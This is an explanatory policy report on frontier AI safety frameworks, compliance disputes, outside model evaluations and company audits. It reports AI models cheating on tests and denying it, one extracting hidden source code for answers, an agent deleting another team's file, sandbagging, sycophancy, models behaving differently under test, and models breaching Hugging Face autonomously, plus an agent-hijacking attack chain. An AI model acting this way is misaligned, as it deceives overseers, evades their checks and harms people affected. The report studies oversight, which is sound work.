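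The case against Google is less clear. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered the mode because it still ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that customers had been using the new model all along, which is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

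### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-documented dispute over whether a developer broke its safety framework began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI published the system card for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) made a weaker claim. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High and treated it as High as a precaution.

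OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists the dangers and required safeguards for each rating. For a model rated High in hacking, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections are meant to stop a model that deceives the company's staff or works against them. The danger column does mention a second capability, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. According to that column, High hacking capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could allow a model to get round the company's controls.

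OpenAI did not have the full protections in place. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework calls for. In a note, the company said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protections only for a model that was rated High in hacking and also had long-range autonomy.

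The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore also its legal duty under SB 53 to follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The company said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure of this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

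The critics' reading fits the text better. The condition about autonomy is missing from the column that sets the requirements. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments the company can use to show that it is protected against misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make that argument in a safeguards report, rather than skip the report. But the ambiguity predates the dispute. In April 2025, ten months earlier, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments.

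OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it admitted having no robust test for it. According to the same system card, US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to apply the same caution to both capabilities.

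The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A week later the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state took no publicly known action against OpenAI until after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Bonta opened a formal investigation in late summer and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

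California sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The announcement presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, so even a victory for the state might not settle what the framework required in February.

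The July breach weakened OpenAI's position in the earlier dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that, even on OpenAI's reading, should have triggered the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made this point to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards it was running for customers at the time would have prevented the breach. Nobody has shown that the protections disputed in February would also have prevented it, but they were meant to apply inside the company, where OpenAI was testing the models.

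### How ambiguous wording defeats verification

People must agree on what a commitment means before anyone can verify that it was kept. On the Midas Project's reading of the framework, an auditor would ask whether OpenAI had adequate misalignment safeguards when it began large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could determine that from the company's records, and almost from its system card alone. On OpenAI's reading, the auditor would first have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI itself could not reliably measure this, so a breach of a commitment with that condition would be almost impossible to detect.

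Vague commitments are hard to score consistently, even for people with no stake in the result. The two people who scored each company on the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues cite the commitments' ambiguity as a main cause.

The same problem came up in July, when several experts thought the models in the Hugging Face breach had reached OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking. One way to reach that rating is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models met a plain reading of that criterion, but conceded to Nolan that the flaws they had exploited might not have been severe enough.

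Breaches of precise rules are also easier to prove. xAI's limit was 50% and the result was 71.9%, so xAI could argue only about which models the limit covered. If officials judged companies by the number of proven breaches, they would reward those with the vaguest frameworks. A fairer approach is to ask each company, before it tests its next model, how it interprets the unclear parts of its framework, so that it cannot choose an interpretation to suit the results.

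### OpenAI's promise to halt development

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's framework is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified matching safeguards. That promise applied to Astra in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting until staff could move them to more secure systems. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

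OpenAI therefore slowed down considerably but did not stop all work. Whether it kept its promise depends on when it settled the Critical standard, because the framework lets development resume once that standard has been written. Neither of the company's statements from those weeks gives a date. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

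This is still the best example of a developer accepting a large burden that its framework called for. The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused, since the Hugging Face breach had just embarrassed OpenAI, which gives both the breach and Astra as reasons.

### Commitments weakened by revision

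A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

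Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has drawn the most criticism, largely because earlier versions had promised the most. Anthropic had committed to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore it. Gallagher argues that if even the most safety-conscious developer keeps its detailed commitments out of its legally enforceable document and then weakens them, the rest of the industry will do the same.

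Gallagher also reports the reasons people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

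Karnofsky's point gives outsiders reason to doubt every good test result from a company if a bad one would force a ruinous pause. A weaker promise could therefore make the tests more believable. Some pressure would remain, because finding a model dangerous can still delay a launch or lead the government to intervene. With the weaker promise, officials also lose a way to check whether Anthropic should have paused. Under the old policy, they could ask whether a model had reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were ready.

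Kaplan's reason is more discouraging, because it applies to every company in a race. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". An official should probably give a promise less weight the more the company would lose by keeping it. Developers have a fairly good record of publishing frameworks and test results, which requires little of them, but a much worse record of keeping promises to stop.

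### Whether the commitments delayed regulation or shaped it

Voluntary commitments may have mainly delayed regulation. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. California's law took effect two and a half years later, and Congress has still not passed a federal law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

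These findings are consistent with the commitments having delayed regulation, but they don't establish it. That would require evidence that legislators would otherwise have acted sooner, which none of these studies looked for.

There is better evidence that the commitments created practices that legislators later wrote into law. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain them. California, New York and the EU then built their rules around the same kind of document. Legislators probably could not have written those rules so quickly without existing frameworks.

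But the laws adopted only part of what companies had promised. The American laws leave out the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped less than two months after California's law took effect. Legislators seem to have taken documentation requirements from the commitments, but not limits. Promises to pause may also have made a legal limit look unnecessary while they lasted. If so, the commitments did delay the most important part of regulation. Given this record, the internal safety teams and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 have a fair chance of becoming legal requirements, perhaps years before any law prohibits models from having particular capabilities.

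## Testing of models by outside evaluators

Officials can rely less on a developer's promises if someone outside the company tests its models. Government institutes and a few private organisations now test many important models, often in the weeks before release. They test how well a model performs dangerous tasks, how it behaves and whether people can bypass its safeguards. They mostly leave it to auditors to examine how the company makes decisions.

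### How an outside test runs

The developer and the evaluator first agree on the test's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three purposes: confirming a developer's claim, checking it with independent methods, or adding expertise the developer lacks. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms are usually set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence a test's timing, scope and publication.

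An outside evaluation's scope limits what it can show. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether it would dramatically speed up the company's AI research. METR did not check whether the model complied with Anthropic's own thresholds or whether it was aligned. An official who read only that "METR tested the model" might assume it had checked both.

The developer then provides access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, examining the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the individual staff members. Transluce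 will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what access it lacked.

Evaluators have the most control during testing, when they choose the tasks and attacks. The main limits at this stage are time, computing power and their own skill.

The developer normally sees a draft before publication, with good reason, since it can correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But the developer's rights often go further. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 test, although METR signed off on the final text. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk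 that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so policymakers will learn least about these models, which customers cannot test either. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

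### What different kinds of access allow

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with filters turned off | That the model can do something dangerous, if a test brings it out; little about dangers the prompts missed |
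| Grey-box | Also see some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and retrain the model on chosen data | How likely particular answers are, and roughly how capable the model could become if someone trained away its refusals |
| White-box | See and change all the internal activity, and retrain the model towards any goal | With the most confidence, whether the model has hidden abilities or behaviours that prompts don't reveal |

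Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A grey-box tester who already had the text of the answer could calculate its probability directly. Grey-box access therefore makes known dangers easier to measure, but it does not guarantee that testers will find unknown ones.

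Developers hesitate to give outside evaluators deeper access because an evaluator, or someone who hacked the evaluator, could use that access to copy the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

The time evaluators get with a model matters about as much as the depth of their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed, so they mainly find the obvious problems.

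### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for many kinds of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* lists AISI's work on the model's alignment, how easily people can monitor it, and the strength of its safeguards. AISI also compares companies' models, and in July 2026 it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

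The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs a developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. It can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, and it tested several from DeepSeek in 2025. Outsiders know less about its work on closed models, partly because the August framework is secret.

METR, the non-profit that wrote the framework template and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, specialises in testing what models can do on their own. It accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access and computing credits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without any company's involvement.

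Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against the people who control them. It tested GPT-5.6 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first "embedded" assessors, who work inside OpenAI (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or controls during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work.

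In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI may be retreating to the weaker commitment it made in the White House accord. That reading seems fair given the terms so far, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

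### Three tests and what changed afterwards

In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI had given CAISI's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they then attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. At first they thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

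This case is close to ideal because the finding was specific, the developer could reproduce it, and the fix required few resources. However, the finding came after launch, so customers were exposed in the meantime.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was much less conclusive. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, another version that METR called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

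| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores from OpenAI, so its evidence was not fully independent. OpenAI made a stronger claim than METR, that the model did not reach even the lower threshold, High.

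METR reported no change to the model as a result of the test. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught the behaviour and shared the incidents. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's testers. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results that August.

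OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts. They gave few false answers but also few useful ones. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear.

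A rival has the expertise to test a frontier model and no reason to flatter it. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both knew they were about to publish results on each other, which may have encouraged them to be polite. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did better on sycophancy, made-up facts and misuse, but it released GPT-5 only weeks after the tests, so the exercise can explain little of that improvement.

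Documented fixes like the one to ChatGPT Agent seem uncommon. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no public record that the company had made a specific and proportionate change in response. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a slightly larger group of 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

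The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because they may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator. Even so, an official who reads about a worrying finding should ask the developer whether it dealt with the problem rather than assume it did.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

Outside evaluators can do some testing without the developer inviting them or reporting the results. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on the company's own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan runs the tests on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in the models' training data.

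Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
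|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst of the 20 models tested, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The difference between Astra and Sol is small enough that it could easily be chance, unlike the difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models are spread across most of the range, so an official using these results should look up the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name.

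The tracker is useful to policymakers mainly because one organisation gives every model the same test, whereas developers choose which results to put in a system card. Its main weakness is that Gray Swan tests models only once they are available, so the results cannot inform the decision to release them and don't cover models that stay inside a company. The questions are also private, so outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's scoring more than if they could rerun the test.

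### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Outside evaluators can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it. If they try and fail, the model may still be capable of it, because a different tester, or the same one with more access or time, might succeed.

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the test is more likely to catch a dangerous model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If the test catches 60% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 29%. If the test catches 95% of them, the estimate falls to 5%. Nobody knows the true catch rate for most tests of frontier models, but more time and deeper access should raise it, so officials need to know the terms of access to judge a clean result.

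The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before its release, so a longer test may describe an older version. An evaluator can repeat a few important tests on the final version. Without these repeat tests or technical proof that the two versions match, outsiders depend on the company's word.

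Test results can go out of date even if evaluators test the right version of a model. The developer may later add a tool or loosen a filter, and users may find better ways to draw out the model's capabilities. UK AISI says independent evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe because the science is too immature. It still values them as a check on companies' claims and as an incentive for companies to put more effort into safety.

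Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

Outside tests can disprove safety claims more easily than they can prove them. A ministry deciding whether to use a model should first ask what the testers were able to try, and then what they found.

### Standards for reports and terms of access

Governments have begun to agree on how evaluators should run and report tests. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, scores the answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that an evaluator should disclose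 enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, for others to repeat it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, works on the terms of agreements between evaluators and developers. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for calling a test independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must have enough technical access to answer the question it is asking and must disclose possible conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist that readers can use to compare tests. METR and Transluce were among the first to adopt the standard.

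In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands. Two months later, Transluce and OpenAI agreed an arrangement that meets some of them.

| The letter's condition | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce is unpaid and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff |
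| Several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons | Transluce will publish its terms and any refusals, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | The announced terms include none |
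| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Transluce has much less |

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they used to or hope to. He cites a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic, during which one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. But a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and left out the talks. Medical journals have long closed this gap by asking authors about the past few years as well as the present.

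## Independent audits of the whole company

An outside evaluation shows how a model behaved during testing. A ministry may also want to know whether the company released the tested version, whether it protects the model's weights, and whether its managers listen to the safety staff. Those questions require an audit of the whole company. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, they thought no full audits of this kind yet existed for frontier AI, although a few reviews had come close.

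### What an audit adds to a model test

Suppose an evaluator spends a month testing a company's public chatbot and finds nothing alarming. The finding could be correct and still give a ministry the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The company probably runs other models too, such as research versions, custom builds for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The chatbot may simply be the best behaved.
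- The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions into a long task.
- The company may protect its public product well and its own servers badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

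An auditor tries to avoid these mistakes by looking at the models, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. Release checklists, meeting notes and decision logs show who approved a model and what they knew at the time. Interviews show whether staff follow the written process and what pressure they are under. An inventory of unreleased models shows the auditor what else could cause harm.

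Records of computing power are useful because training a large model takes a lot of it. If a company could account for only 80% of the time its chips were running, an auditor would ask about the other 20%. The explanation might be poor bookkeeping, which is worrying in itself, or an undisclosed training run.

The things an audit examines change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit is therefore much better suited to assessing how a company makes decisions than what its newest model can do.

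### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit could be three weeks with a test account or three years inside the company. To help readers tell the difference, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. Audits at all four levels are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness, and those at the upper two are also meant to catch deliberate deception.

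| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of test and training logs; safety cases; decision and computing records; staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
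| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, spend a limited time trying to break the safeguards, read what the company gives them and ask key staff who reports to whom. They can find dangers that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a policy and the paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to elicit, and they have little chance of noticing a hidden model, because they accept most of what the company tells them. For example, they could justifiably conclude that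 three weeks of testing had found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Some professions would not call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it as a starting point because it is better than self-assessment.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether it described them accurately, attack the safeguards at length, and look for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. They compare the audited model's statistical "signature" with that of the model customers are using. They also read release checklists and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. This work can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows, at least in the areas they sample, but a company that kept a second model secret could still pass. The auditors could justifiably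 conclude, for example, that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for a particular model.

Auditors at AAL-3 stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. They monitor training and deployment continuously, so they should discover most concealment and any large secret training run, provided the records of computing power are good. They could then state that they had seen every major training run and that the computing records ruled out any others above an agreed size. Someone might still fool them by tampering with the monitoring system or colluding with others to defeat it.

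AAL-4 is more like verifying an arms control treaty than like accounting. Several unconnected teams inspect the company without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing power. They aim to detect even small secret training runs by a rich company determined to cheat. The auditors could then justifiably conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check an AI agreement between the United States and China.

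The level describes only how confident the auditors are, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### The reviews closest to an audit so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low, so its work was closer to an audit than to an ordinary test that produces a score.

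They also mention an outside review of the safety work behind gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI released publicly. A review before release is especially valuable for such models because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. However, Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for models whose weights stay private, and only part of the scheme applies to open ones.

The reviewers in these early projects had little access by the standards of AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues write that the deepest access they knew of any outside evaluator receiving by the end of 2025 consisted of testing through the ordinary programming interface, versions of models that don't refuse requests, the models' written reasoning, a few internal documents, private assurances from the company on specific points, and one staff interview. One interview provides very little evidence about how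 a company makes decisions.

The AAL-1 label also warrants caution because several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, whose review they were classifying. Other co-authors work at organisations that could expect to be hired for audits, including Apollo Research and Transluce.

Reviews like METR's can still give the public information that the published report does not contain. When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version left out. An auditor who has seen such passages can tell the public whether the company had good reason to remove them and whether they would have changed the conclusion.

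### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. The best-documented outside assessments of 2026 fall short of that level. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were too few, and so are Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough, but Apollo is studying how the models behave, and AAL-2 would also require examining how OpenAI decides on releases.

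The forecast therefore looks at least six months too early. It was a forecast of what would be possible, though, and a company could have commissioned a confidential AAL-2 audit. The auditors due under the White House accord might also work at AAL-2, but the accord doesn't specify how deeply they must look. AAL-3 by early 2027 now seems very unlikely.

### Illinois's audit duty, step by step

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, under an act passed by the Illinois General Assembly. The state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

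1. **Who.** The duty applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
2. **When.** The developer must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later, and then every year.
3. **Competence.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other.
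4. **Access.** The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It can set security conditions, such as making the auditor read them on its premises.
5. **Report.** The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
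6. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the requirement takes effect. To convince policymakers sooner, a developer could publish the results of its trial, including any problems found.

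### What an Illinois audit can and cannot establish

The audit mainly tests whether a developer followed its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this requirement relatively modest because the auditor does not judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough.

The audit reaches slightly beyond the framework because it covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, and that section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking compliance with that ban is the closest an Illinois audit comes to assessing whether a model is safe. Suppose a company told the public that its model posed almost no biological risk while its own tests showed the model helping novices through difficult laboratory work. An auditor who found those results should report a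 deviation, even if the company had followed every step of its framework.

The statute limits the audit to compliance with one section of the act, which leaves out the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor would still look at how a company handles incidents, because the company's framework has to describe that. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act.

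If state officials ask for the auditor's report, the developer can black out trade secrets, security details and certain other material. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted report these officials hold from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected them to obtain one somehow.

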